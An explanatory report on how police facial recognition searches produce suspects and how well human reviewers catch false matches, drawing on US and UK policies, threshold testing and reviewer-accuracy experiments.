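# Human Review of Facial Recognition Matches in Criminal Investigations, and Whether Defendants Are Told

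## How does a face search produce a named suspect?

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it mainly to identify an unknown person in a picture, often one from a security camera. The software searches a database of named people for the faces most like the one in the picture. A reviewer then looks through the results and decides whether any of them could be the same person. If one could, the name goes to a detective and that person becomes a suspect, though they may know nothing about the crime.

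Facial recognition arrived in American criminal justice in the 2000s and came into wider use in the 2010s, according to a 2024 US Department of Justice (DOJ) report on AI in criminal justice. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has run face searches since 2011, and British police have been able to search their shared national database since 2013. Police in both countries put a lot of weight on human review of the results, which is supposed to stop a mere resemblance from leading to an arrest. It is hard to judge whether it does without knowing what the software gives the reviewer.

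### Searching after the event

The searches in this report are retrospective, meaning that police run them after a crime on an image they already hold. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a public guide for England and Wales, distinguishes these from live facial recognition, in which a camera on a van or lamppost scans passers-by against a watchlist of wanted people. When the software flags someone, nearby officers compare the two pictures and can speak to the person. Police in South Wales and Gwent also use a phone app to identify someone they have stopped who cannot or will not give a name. Unlocking a phone is different because it is a one-to-one check, comparing the face in front of the phone with the one stored on it.

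Accuracy figures for one use of facial recognition don't apply to another. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a false positive rate of 0.0003% for the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25, with 2,067 of 2,077 alerts correct. But that rate is false alerts as a share of all the faces that passed the cameras, and the software ignored any resemblance scoring below 0.6. A retrospective search may have no minimum score, and it compares one face with millions.

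### From the shop camera to the search

Suppose a man steals razors from a shop and a camera above the till records him. A detective collects the footage and takes stills from it. The still that police submit to the search is called the probe image.

New York City detectives can't run a face search themselves. Under the NYPD's public policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), they send the stills and a case number to a specialist investigator, who either picks the probe image or rejects all the stills as unsuitable and asks for better ones. The investigator may crop or rotate the image and correct its brightness, but may not make changes that affect the features of the face.

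Picture quality matters a good deal in a face search, and is commonly measured by the number of pixels between the pupils. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) cite a forensic standards body's advice that the software works better with 64 to 128 pixels, and surveillance footage often has fewer. They reconstructed the usual process from the court files of a Michigan shop theft, in which police rated the stills as poor but searched with one anyway. Extra faces in a picture also cause problems. Inspectors of British police found that officers had uploaded blurred photographs and frames with several people in them, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition* (2026).

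A face search can identify only people whose photographs are in the database being searched, which is called the gallery. The NYPD ordinarily searches only arrest and parole photographs, excluding those from sealed arrests, so a person with no police record will not normally come up. The Michigan gallery held about 49 million images, including current and expired driving-licence photographs, so a search there could also return drivers with no police record.

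### How software ranks faces

The software first finds the face in the probe image, and a neural network converts it into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network on large numbers of photographs until two pictures of the same person tend to give similar lists and pictures of different people tend to give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything as simple as the length of a nose. The gallery images also have templates, so the software searches by comparing lists.

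One common comparison is cosine similarity. For templates *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers. A result of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have almost nothing in common. Commercial products use their own scales, so a score of 0.8 from one company's software is not equivalent to a score of 0.8 from another's.

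The software calculates a similarity score for every image in the gallery, sorts the images from highest score to lowest, and shows the top ones as the candidate list. The length of that list is adjustable. When GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the FBI's national photo search in 2016, users could choose to receive between 2 and 50 candidates. In the Michigan theft, two algorithms returned 243 candidates each.

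### When the culprit is not in the gallery

The software ranks the photographs the same way whether or not the razor thief is in the gallery. If police in a city like New York search arrest photographs for a man who has never been arrested, software set to return 50 candidates will still list 50 innocent people in order of resemblance, and the list will look just like one that includes him.

The remedy is a threshold, a score below which the software returns nobody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured what a threshold buys. The laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use on the Police National Database, with a gallery of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the first group, which is close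 to perfect. Every search in the second group was bound to return only wrong people. With a threshold the results, scaled to 1,000 searches of each kind, were these:

| Threshold | Person not in the gallery: searches that still return someone | Person in the gallery: searches that find them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 326 | 998 |
| 0.75 | 131 | 995 |
| 0.80 | 27 | 990 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 974 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 919 |

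These results come from good photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a gallery roughly a hundredth the size of the national one. Shop-camera stills and a full-size gallery would probably give worse results at the same settings. Error rates also differed by race. Among people who were not in the gallery, a search at a threshold of 0.80 wrongly returned someone for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

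The probability that a high-scoring match shows the same person depends partly on how often the culprit is in the gallery, so a high score does not by itself mean a high probability. Suppose the laboratory's rates hold for 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80. If the culprit is in the gallery in 500 of them, about 495 searches find the culprit and about 14 return an innocent person, so fewer than 3 in 100 of the names are wrong. If the culprit is in the gallery in only 50, about 50 searches find the culprit and 26 return an innocent person, so a third of the names are wrong even though the software and threshold are the same.

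Police still have a reason to keep thresholds low, because a high threshold excludes some real culprits. British police chiefs raised the national database's threshold after receiving the laboratory's findings in 2024, then lowered it again within the month. According to police documents quoted in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the higher setting greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained of "results of limited benefit". In the United States, the *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), guidance from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recommends that every system have a minimum threshold and that police override it only in emergencies. A lower threshold puts more wrong faces on the list, which someone must then rule out by eye.

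### Why a bigger gallery finds better look-alikes

Police like large galleries because the culprit is more likely to be in one, but a large gallery is also more likely to include someone else who closely resembles the culprit.

Suppose an innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of scoring above a high threshold when compared with the thief's picture. In a gallery of *N* people, the chance that at least one innocent person passes the threshold is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. That is 0.05% for a gallery of 500 and about 16% for 180,000. In a gallery of 19 million, police should expect around 19 such people. A larger gallery does not change the thief's own score, if he is in it. These figures are rough, because real galleries hold several pictures of some people and members of the thief's demographic group matter most.

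Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, observed this effect in real booking photographs. They chose eight people as stand-in culprits, removed them from the galleries and recorded the cosine similarity between each culprit and the best-ranked innocent person. The average was 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.249 in one of 5,000 and 0.406 in one of 24,000. The sample of culprits was small, all the photographs were of Black men, and only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries was statistically significant. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the photo collection. Still, the increase is expected from the arithmetic, and earlier studies that they review found the same pattern. They also suggest that in galleries as large as those police use, the top-ranked innocent person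 may be almost certain to be a double of the culprit, which is not an unreasonable extrapolation but rests on three small galleries.

A false match is a candidate whom the software or a person mistakes for the person in the probe image. False matches from a face search differ from most other mistakes about identity. If police pick up a man because he was near the shop, the footage may clear him, since he will usually look nothing like the thief. But a man whom the software has picked out of 19 million has come to police attention because he looks like the thief.

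### From the candidate list to the arrest

A reviewer then compares the probe image with the candidates, looking at features such as ears, hairlines and scars, and chooses one face or none. In New York, a colleague and a supervisor must look as well. The reviewer may choose a face that the software did not rank first. In the Michigan theft, the analyst chose the wrong man, whose face one algorithm had ranked ninth.

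If the reviewer chooses a candidate, the detective gets a report. The NYPD's report contains the probe image and a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest or a search warrant. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) likewise requires a statement, partly in capitals, that the result is not a positive identification. The usual term for such a result is an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but does not by itself identify a suspect. British police call it intelligence, not evidence.

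The detective is then supposed to look for corroboration, meaning evidence that ties the man to the theft and does not come from the face search. His phone may place him near the shop that afternoon, or officers may find the razors. A check may also show that he was at work forty miles away. A common next step is a line-up. In the United States, an officer typically shows a witness, such as the shop assistant, six photographs, one of the suspect and five of people known to be innocent. If the assistant picks the suspect, the detective may ask a judge for an arrest warrant.

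The judge must find probable cause, a reasonable factual basis for believing that this person committed this crime. This standard is much lower than the proof required at trial. Argueta and colleagues note that in many of the known wrongful arrests, the witness's choice seems to have been the only evidence besides the face search. Once the judge signs the warrant, officers arrest the man.

In discovery, the prosecution gives the defence material from the investigation. This is the main way a defendant might learn of the face search. In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence, and the case ends without a trial.

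### How much police use it

Shop theft is a typical use of face search. Cheshire police have built retrospective search into their case management system specifically for theft and similar crimes, according to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025).

UK police now make more than 300,000 retrospective search requests a year, according to a national inspection summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026). POST's count for 2024 was 252,798. Use varies widely between forces. Some made fewer than a thousand requests in the year to March 2026, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) gives 31,078 national-database searches for the Metropolitan Police in 2023–24, against 3,813 for the whole of Scotland. These counts don't show how many searches produced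 a suspect, or how often it was the right one, and the inspectors found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

The British national gallery holds about 19 million custody images. In the United States, the FBI's photo system already held over 30 million in 2016, and Argueta and colleagues cite an estimate that public databases contain pictures of 117 million Americans. The largest galleries they mention hold more than 70 billion images.

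### Why everything rests on the reviewer

The software can return no faces only if it uses a threshold, and police set thresholds low enough to keep finding culprits, so some wrong faces come through. With or without a threshold, the reviewer is the first person who can say that the thief is not on the list. Merino and colleagues quote guidance in which an association of big-city police chiefs calls the review "arguably the most important" step.

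Officials rely heavily on human review. *Summary* (2025), the British government's account of the laboratory's tests, responds to the finding of bias partly with a new algorithm and partly with what it calls manual safeguards, in which a trained user and then an investigating officer look at every potential match. An NYPD representative similarly told New York's city council in February 2025 that nobody is arrested on a match alone and that human beings are part of the process, according to citymeetings.nyc's transcript, *facial recognition technology and concerns about algorithmic bias* (2025).

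Having a person review matches does not guarantee that errors are caught. Announcing its findings in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (2026), the British police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that a potential match needs corroborating. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so it did not measure how far operators correct the software's bias.

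## What must the human reviewer do?

The analyst searching for the razor thief must now compare a still from the shop with photographs of perhaps 50 candidates. The analyst has probably never met the thief or any of the candidates.

Reviewers usually seem to conclude that none of the candidates is the person sought. Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24 produced 57 matches or leads, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). Detroit police ran nine searches in a recent year and got one lead, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Some of these searches may have returned no candidates, so the figures don't show how often a reviewer rejected the software's candidates.

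Some candidates are easy to reject. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner notes that a search for an older bald white man may return a young Black woman with a full head of hair. Candidates who resemble the person in the search image are harder to judge.

### Comparing faces feature by feature

Much of the guidance on comparing faces comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG). According to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*, its members are more than 50 police agencies, intelligence agencies and businesses, most of them American, and include companies that develop facial recognition. FISWG works closely with OSAC, a set of committees that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to produce forensic standards.

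OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard, recommends morphological analysis, in which the reviewer compares faces one feature at a time instead of judging the overall likeness. ASTM International's *ASTM E3149-18* (2018), a checklist for the method, has three levels. The reviewer starts with components such as the ear, moves on to the parts of each component, such as the lobe and outer rim, and then examines the fine detail of those parts. The reviewer also considers scars, marks and tattoos.

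Suppose the thief's ear lobe runs straight into his jaw and a candidate's lobe hangs free. The analyst has to decide whether the camera angle, lighting or blur could account for the difference. If nothing could, the candidate is the wrong man, however alike the two are otherwise. Similarities can't prove that a candidate is the thief, because the software picked every candidate for looking like him.

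OSAC warns reviewers not to sort features into types such as "Roman nose", because different people sort the same nose differently. Reviewers may lay one photograph over another only as an aid, and only if both cameras had the same viewpoint. They should not measure distances or angles on the face at all, because the lens, the pose and the distance to the camera all change the result. Detroit's analysts learn face comparison from the FBI, and a March 2024 presentation by Detroit police describes that training as covering the "measurements of facial features". Either that description is imprecise or the analysts are learning a method that OSAC rules out.

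OSAC recommends morphological analysis mainly because practitioners agree on it, though the guide also cites a study that found it accurate. The recommendation doesn't establish how well reviewers use the method in practice, and they can follow it and still reach the wrong answer.

### A quick review or a full examination

The same guide distinguishes three levels of care. An assessment is a quick look, such as a border officer's glance from a passport to the traveller. A review is more careful and is what police normally do with a candidate list. An examination is the most rigorous level, often for use in court, and the examiner documents it in more detail.

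All three can follow the same four steps. The reviewer decides whether the image is good enough to use, compares the faces and forms an opinion, and then someone else verifies that opinion. But under the guide, verification should happen in an examination, may happen in a review and rarely happens in an assessment. So a single analyst could choose the razor suspect without anyone checking and still be within the guidance.

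OSAC's draft *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021) sets out the training for each role. It distinguishes awareness (a general familiarity with the subject), competency (which a trainee must demonstrate before working alone) and proficiency (which requires continuing tests). Facial reviewers should be proficient in everything except presenting evidence in court, where competency is enough. Facial examiners should be proficient in that too, and preferably have a relevant degree. Both should take an aptitude test before they start and do a period of supervised casework.

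This is a fairly demanding standard for reviewers, but it is only a draft recommendation, and it leaves the topics and the length of the supervised period to others. NIST lists separate guides for training reviewers and examiners as still under development. There is also no professional certificate that a police force could require. The December 2024 federal guidance by DHS, DOJ and OSTP (the homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office) said that the International Association for Identification was finalising two certificates, one for reviewers and one for examiners, but the association's *Discipline Overview* states that it offers no certification in facial identification. The association does recommend that skilled practitioners spend at least half of their working time on facial identification.

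Police policies are vaguer than this about training, and job titles don't indicate how much of it reviewers have had. Detroit calls its reviewers examiners, New York calls them facial recognition investigators and Indiana calls them analysts, but all of them do what OSAC would class as a review. The NYPD requires training in the technology and in "image comparison principles", but doesn't specify a length or a pass mark. The British government describes its operators as specially trained. In Scotland, 320 people could search the national database in late 2024. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that users take a two-day course which covers face search but does not evaluate their use of it. Police Scotland's guidance did not cover the limitations of the technology or automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily.

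### Who checks the reviewer's choice

Officials use "human review" for three different arrangements. In the first, one person chooses a face from the list and nobody else looks. In the second, a colleague or supervisor looks at that choice and approves it. In the third, an independent second review, another person compares the faces without knowing what the first one decided.

Detroit's May 2024 policy is among the strictest on approval. It is part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), which closed a wrongful-arrest lawsuit. Detroit would not run the razor search, because it allows face searches only for murder, sexual assault, aggravated assault, robbery and the most serious home break-ins. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2019) covers a unit that runs searches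 for police forces across the state and beyond. The table compares these two policies with the other rules.

| Rules | Who chooses | Who looks next | Must the first choice be hidden? | What the detective gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2026 | Facial recognition investigator | Other investigators, then a supervisor who decides | No | Probe image and a warning |
| Detroit, 2024 | Examiner | A second examiner and a supervisor; all three sign | No | Detailed lead report and a warning |
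| Indiana, 2019 | Analyst | Other analysts "should" review | No | Candidate images and a warning |
| UK national database | Trained operator | Investigating officer | No | The operator's match, as intelligence |
| US federal guidance, 2024 | Trained user | Agencies should consider several independent reviewers | Only if the agency adopts independent review | A result to use only as a lead |

New York's peer reviewers receive the chosen candidate, so they presumably know whom the first investigator picked. The NYPD does not set the number of reviewers or require them all to agree. If opinions differ, the supervisor, who has the final say, tells staff to keep looking for a possible match. Under the policy, the requesting detective does a background check on the candidate before the peer review, but there is no rule on whether the reviewers may know the results. If they learn that the candidate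 has several convictions for shoplifting, they may find the resemblance more convincing.

Detroit's rule is clearer. An examiner who finds a candidate must "corroborate" the lead with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, so one refusal should stop it. But their agreement is not corroboration in the usual sense, because they are all judging the same two pictures. Examiners who want more analysis to confirm a lead can also ask the Michigan State Police to search the state's database. This may turn up a better photograph of the candidate, or a better candidate. If the same man ranks first again, that is weaker confirmation, because the second search relies on the same resemblance as the first.

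Indiana's wording is less strict. Analysts "shall" compare the images in accordance with their training, but they "should" submit their results to other analysts. An analyst who didn't submit their results would be departing from good practice, but it is unclear whether they would be breaking a rule. The centre reissued its policy in 2022.

*Police use of facial recognition* says that the second person in the British system is the investigating officer, who also considers the other evidence. The officer knows more about the case than the operator and may notice, for example, that the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime. But the officer is a poor check on the face comparison itself. The guide mentions no training in face comparison for this role, and a specialist has already picked out the candidate before the officer sees it.

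### What an independent second review would add

A second reviewer helps more if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose a reviewer shown a close look-alike wrongly accepts him as a match one time in five. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, both will accept him 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second reviewer knows the first's choice and goes along with a wrong one three times in four, both will accept him 15% of the time (0.2 × 0.75), which is not much better than the 20% for one reviewer alone.

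These numbers are invented, and real reviewers would fall somewhere in between even if neither knew the other's choice, because a face that fools one careful person is likely to fool another. Requiring agreement also means losing more true matches, which gives police who want to catch the thief a reason to object. If each reviewer recognises a true match nine times in ten, two independent reviewers will both recognise it 81% of the time, and three will all recognise it 73% of the time.

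At least one supplier recommends blind peer review. In the model process from IDEMIA (2025), which makes some of the NYPD's software, a facial expert goes through the candidate list and two others then review the result blind. The investigation team hears of a match only if all three agree. A checklist for lawyers from Courthouse Libraries BC in Canada includes whether a second reviewer verified the match blind. DHS, DOJ and OSTP recommended only that agencies consider multiple independent reviewers "whenever possible", in a guidance report that the Justice Department has since archived.

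A second reviewer who receives one still and one custody photograph can guess that a colleague thinks they match. To keep the review blind, it would be better to hand over the whole candidate list, or to mix the chosen face with several that the first reviewer rejected. The order of the list matters too, because a ranking shows the reviewer which faces the software scored as most similar. DHS, DOJ and OSTP suggest that agencies consider using an unranked list, or hiding the similarity scores unless the operator asks for them. As an alternative, they suggest a ranked list with scores and a caution that the top candidate is not necessarily the best match. They don't choose between these options, and they describe the research on reducing automation bias as still developing.

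OSAC's definition of verification covers both a "review" of another examiner's opinion and an "independent analysis" of it, so a police force could report that it verifies every match without ever hiding the first examiner's answer from the reviewer.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act applies to systems that identify people remotely, including searches of recorded images. It requires safeguards to ensure that nobody acts on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act doesn't define "separately", so a police force might argue that the second person can check the match after learning the first one's verdict.

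The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are not automatically exempt, but a member state can exempt them. This exception matters because a mistake in a police search can most easily lead to an arrest. Under the Act as adopted, the rule would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so the rule can bind police now only if that postponement did not become law.

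### What goes into the report

The policies vary a good deal in how much anyone could find out about why the analyst chose the razor suspect if he turns out to be the wrong man.

The NYPD lists only the probe image and the warning as contents of its report. Detroit's policy requires the report to show the probe image both as police received it and as they edited it, and to identify anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. The report must also give the date of the candidate's photograph and the number and dates of any other photographs of that person in the database.

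Those last details can cast doubt on a match. If the database holds six photographs of the candidate and the software returned only one, the other five are evidence against the match. If his photograph is 12 years old, the analyst compared the thief with the candidate as he looked 12 years earlier.

Detroit's form also has a space for the number of candidates the software returned, but not for the suspect's rank or similarity score, or for the features that persuaded the examiner. An earlier policy from the Detroit Police Department (2020) required a report on how the examiner reached the conclusion. The 2024 policy replaced this with the information about image quality and other photographs, which is easier for an outsider to check but doesn't explain the examiner's judgement. Neither New York nor Detroit requires a note that a colleague disagreed about a match, so a detective may not learn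 of the disagreement.

At the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center, examiners may brighten or sharpen a copy of the probe image for the search, but the center's definition of an examiner requires them to compare the candidates with the original. This rule is sensible because an edit that helps the software find a candidate might also make him look more like the culprit.

DHS, DOJ and OSTP recommend logging the time, user, image, image quality and settings of each search, and keeping the log for a reasonable period in case of a challenge. Logs are meant for checking how officers use the system, so someone has to review them. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that the national database's logs identify its users and the people whose records they view, but that Police Scotland did not audit face searches. In most parts of Scotland, supervisors had to approve search requests, but nobody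 recorded their refusals.

### What "a lead only" forbids

The report the detective receives usually includes a warning that the result is only a lead. The 2019 Indiana policy and Detroit's 2020 and 2024 policies have almost the same sentence, with the same words in capitals, which suggests a common template. Detroit's version took effect in September 2019, according to the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group.

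Written policies give a face match very little weight. The formula rules out an arrest or a warrant based on the match alone. In New York it also rules out a stop, which needs less justification than an arrest under American law. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* treats the probe image of an unknown suspect as a tip, and the centre's 2019 policy classes tips as information that may fall short of reasonable suspicion.

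It still gives the detective a name. Detroit's lead report form has spaces for the candidate's date of birth, address and social media accounts, and in most places a detective may use such details to visit the candidate, question his employer or look through his public posts. But the formula does not require the detective to consider anyone else on the candidate list, or to look for an alibi before looking for evidence of guilt.

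The NYPD says it has never arrested anyone solely because of a face search. That could be true even if officers had made arrests on a match and one weak piece of additional evidence, such as the fact that the man lives near the shop. The policy requires probable cause with "other corroborating evidence", but doesn't define what counts. It describes the detective's background check as a way to corroborate a match, but everyone in New York's usual gallery has a police record, so finding that the suspect has one barely distinguishes him from the other 49 candidates. A record of stealing razors from the same chain would be better evidence, though many people in a city may have one.

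Detroit's policy closes much of this gap. It requires additional independent, reliable evidence for an arrest, and expressly rules out arrests based only on a face match and a witness's choice from a line-up. The detective must record the additional evidence on a form with boxes for things like DNA, fingerprints and phone records. Two commanding officers must then approve the arrest or the warrant request in writing. Any violation is classed as major misconduct, and the remedy is dismissal. There is still room for judgement, since the form also has boxes for witness statements and for "other", but a commander must at least look at what the detective entered before signing.

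There is a reasonable case for the weaker formula. Police follow up anonymous calls without demanding forensic proof, and fully examining every face search would take skilled examiners a lot of time, most of it spent on searches that lead nowhere. A quick review is good enough if later evidence will expose a mistake.

Reviewers and detectives can each rely too much on the other to catch mistakes. OSAC makes verification optional in a review, partly to save time and staff, and the lead-only rule makes that look safe because a detective will investigate further. But the detective receives a name that trained people have already approved, and may feel that most of the work is done. A face match also isn't quite like an anonymous call, because even a wrong match will look like the thief. If the detective's next evidence is another person's opinion that the suspect looks like the man in the footage,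 it may only repeat the error.

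## How often does a human reviewer catch a false match?

People recognise faces they know well, even in bad pictures. A shop assistant who went to school with the razor thief might name him from a blurred still. The analyst has never met him, and it is much harder to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10–30% of such comparisons wrong, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from barely better than chance to almost perfect.

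Police reviewers see faces that software has picked from a large gallery because they look like the culprit, so general error rates may understate how often reviewers are wrong. The share of the software's false matches that reviewers reject is a more useful measure.

### A test using the software's mistakes

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, using four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. Each algorithm compared good photographs of about 2,000 people with one another, and the researchers collected pairs of different people who had received high similarity scores. They sorted these false matches into three bands representing three security settings. At the lowest setting, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 comparisons of different people would score high enough to pass as a match. At the highest, between 1 in 100,000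 and 1 in a million would. The researchers left out twins and took each algorithm's three most similar pairs from each band.

The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine false matches and three true ones. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. "Not sure" counted as a rejection. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes.

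The volunteers accepted 67% of the true pairs. They wrongly accepted about 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest security setting and 21% at the highest. The paper's statement that detection fell by more than half at the highest setting doesn't fit these figures. Wrong acceptances more than doubled, but detection fell only from about 91% to 79%.

Hit rates and false-alarm rates both depend on how willing someone is to say "same", so the researchers also calculated a measure of ability that allows for this:

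*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0. The volunteers scored 1.81 on the easiest band, 1.70 on the middle one and 1.24 on the hardest, so most of the decline came between the middle and hardest bands.

So even untrained people removed about four in five of the hardest false matches, but they worked under good conditions. All the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. The volunteers compared two faces at a time and didn't know the algorithm's result for them. The analyst with the razor case, by contrast, has a still from a shop camera and a list of 50 candidates, all selected by the software.

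The experiment also used many more volunteers than faces. Some pairs appeared in more than one version of the test, so the 67% and 21% figures at the highest setting rest on only 15 different pairs, six true and nine false, going by the overlaps the paper describes. The true pairs were unusually hard, because the researchers chose the lowest-scoring ones that still passed the strictest threshold. Since three-quarters of the pairs were false, the volunteers may also have got into the habit of answering "different".

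### Stricter settings leave harder faces

A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer mistakes overall, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches that get through, so this is not a reason for police to loosen their thresholds. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 lets through 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who performed like the volunteers would wrongly accept nearly 90 of them. A threshold with a rate of 1 in 100,000 lets through 10, of which they would wrongly accept about 2.

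Large galleries are a bigger concern because they are likely to contain closer lookalikes than the experiment tested. No false match in the experiment was closer than the kind that turns up once in a million comparisons. At that rate, a search of the British national gallery should find around 19 innocent people who score higher than any false match the volunteers saw. Edakoth and colleagues had too few such pairs to include and expect reviewers to do worse on them. The 21% is therefore probably too low for untrained people reviewing the top of a national candidate list.

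The choice of algorithm seemed to matter too. Volunteers wrongly accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth (calculated from the published sensitivity figures). Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how well people can catch a product's errors as well as how many errors it makes. Testing this before buying is sensible, but each percentage comes from three pairs of faces, and a different three might have ranked the algorithms differently.

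### Picking a face from a list

A reviewer can make more kinds of mistakes with a candidate list than with a single pair of faces. If the culprit is on the list, the reviewer may choose someone else or choose nobody. If he isn't, choosing anyone is a mistake.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of possible matches like those used at the Australian Passport Office. Staff there compare new applicants with existing passport holders to find anyone who already has a passport in another name. For the test, Cognitec software, which British police also use, searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like the applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant, taken nearly ten years earlier on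 average for adults.

Thirty-six students went first, with no time limit on each list. They gave the right answer for 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds a list and compared three groups:

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
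| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff did no better than the untrained group, even though they had been in the job for eight years on average and passport officers who used the system checked about 60 lists a day. Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have detected no fraud and accused no one, but would still have scored 50%, because the right face was missing from half the lists.

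White and colleagues compared these results with an older experiment in which people chose among ten faces and were wrong about 30% of the time. The pictures in that experiment were taken minutes apart, so ageing accounts for some of the difference. But ageing can't explain why people in the newer study so often chose someone when the right face was absent, since there was no aged photograph to recognise. The researchers attribute these mistakes to the software's search of a million faces, which finds more confusing look-alikes than a person choosing from a small collection would.

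Police lists are usually longer than eight. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested novices and experienced reviewers on lists of different lengths. According to Argueta and colleagues, the experienced reviewers were Australian government employees working as face examiners, and they saw lists of 10, 50 and 100. Both groups had more false alarms and fewer hits with lists of 100, and they took longer and felt less sure. Accurate answers tended to come quickly. When a first search failed, people then did something closer to guessing. Each list in the Michigan theft was more than twice as long as the longest list in this study.

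The layout of the list may matter as well. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, built a copy of the system that Italian police use, which always returns 50 candidates. Their 180 untrained volunteers studied a face for five seconds and then searched for it in a list. They could bring up the face again beside any candidate. When the right person was absent, they still chose someone in 28% of the lists if the candidates appeared together in a grid, and in about 40% if the candidates appeared one or four at a time. The volunteers relied partly on memory, which made their task harder than an analyst's, so the difference between layouts is more informative than the rates.

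Volunteers who made more side-by-side comparisons also chose slightly more wrong faces. This fits Heyer and colleagues' finding and suggests that telling an untrained reviewer to look harder won't help much, although it might only mean that people who were struggling looked more often.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older algorithms with lists from newer ones based on deep learning, the neural-network method that current products use. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, people reviewing the newer lists made fewer correct choices when the right person was on the list and fewer correct rejections when he wasn't. The passport experiment, in which people got about half the lists wrong, used software from before deep learning, so today's lists may be harder. These comparisons leave out the fact that newer software lists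 the culprit more often when he is in the gallery, which gives reviewers more chances to identify him.

### What trained examiners add

The results from the seven examiners at the passport office are among the better evidence for human review. These examiners outperformed their colleagues by about 20 percentage points. They chose the wrong face much less often, which helps protect innocent people, though they were as likely as everyone else to say that the right person was absent when he was there.

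Examiners also did better in other experiments. In early tests by NIST, forensic examiners who compare faces for law enforcement outperformed students and other people who worked in facial recognition on three sets of hard pairs. Examiners also did best as a group in a later comparison using very difficult pairs, according to UNSW (2018), the Australian university where one of the researchers worked. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article on the same research, reports that some people with no specialist training or experience did well enough that selecting people for natural ability also looks promising.

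Individual accuracy varied widely within every group in that comparison, however, from about 50%, which is near guessing, to 100%. Passport staff in the candidate-list experiment ranged from 20% to 85%, and those who had worked there longer did no better. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) also found that neither experience nor training predicted accuracy. Officers in that study compared photo cards with the people who presented them, and accepted 14% of the cards that showed someone else.

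Examiners may therefore be better partly because people with a talent for faces take up the work and stay in it. The 2015 experiment couldn't separate talent from training, and White and colleagues noted that nobody had shown the existing training guidelines worked. They recommended testing staff and selecting the best. A later study with the same kind of passport lists, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, examined which staff should do this work and how to choose them.

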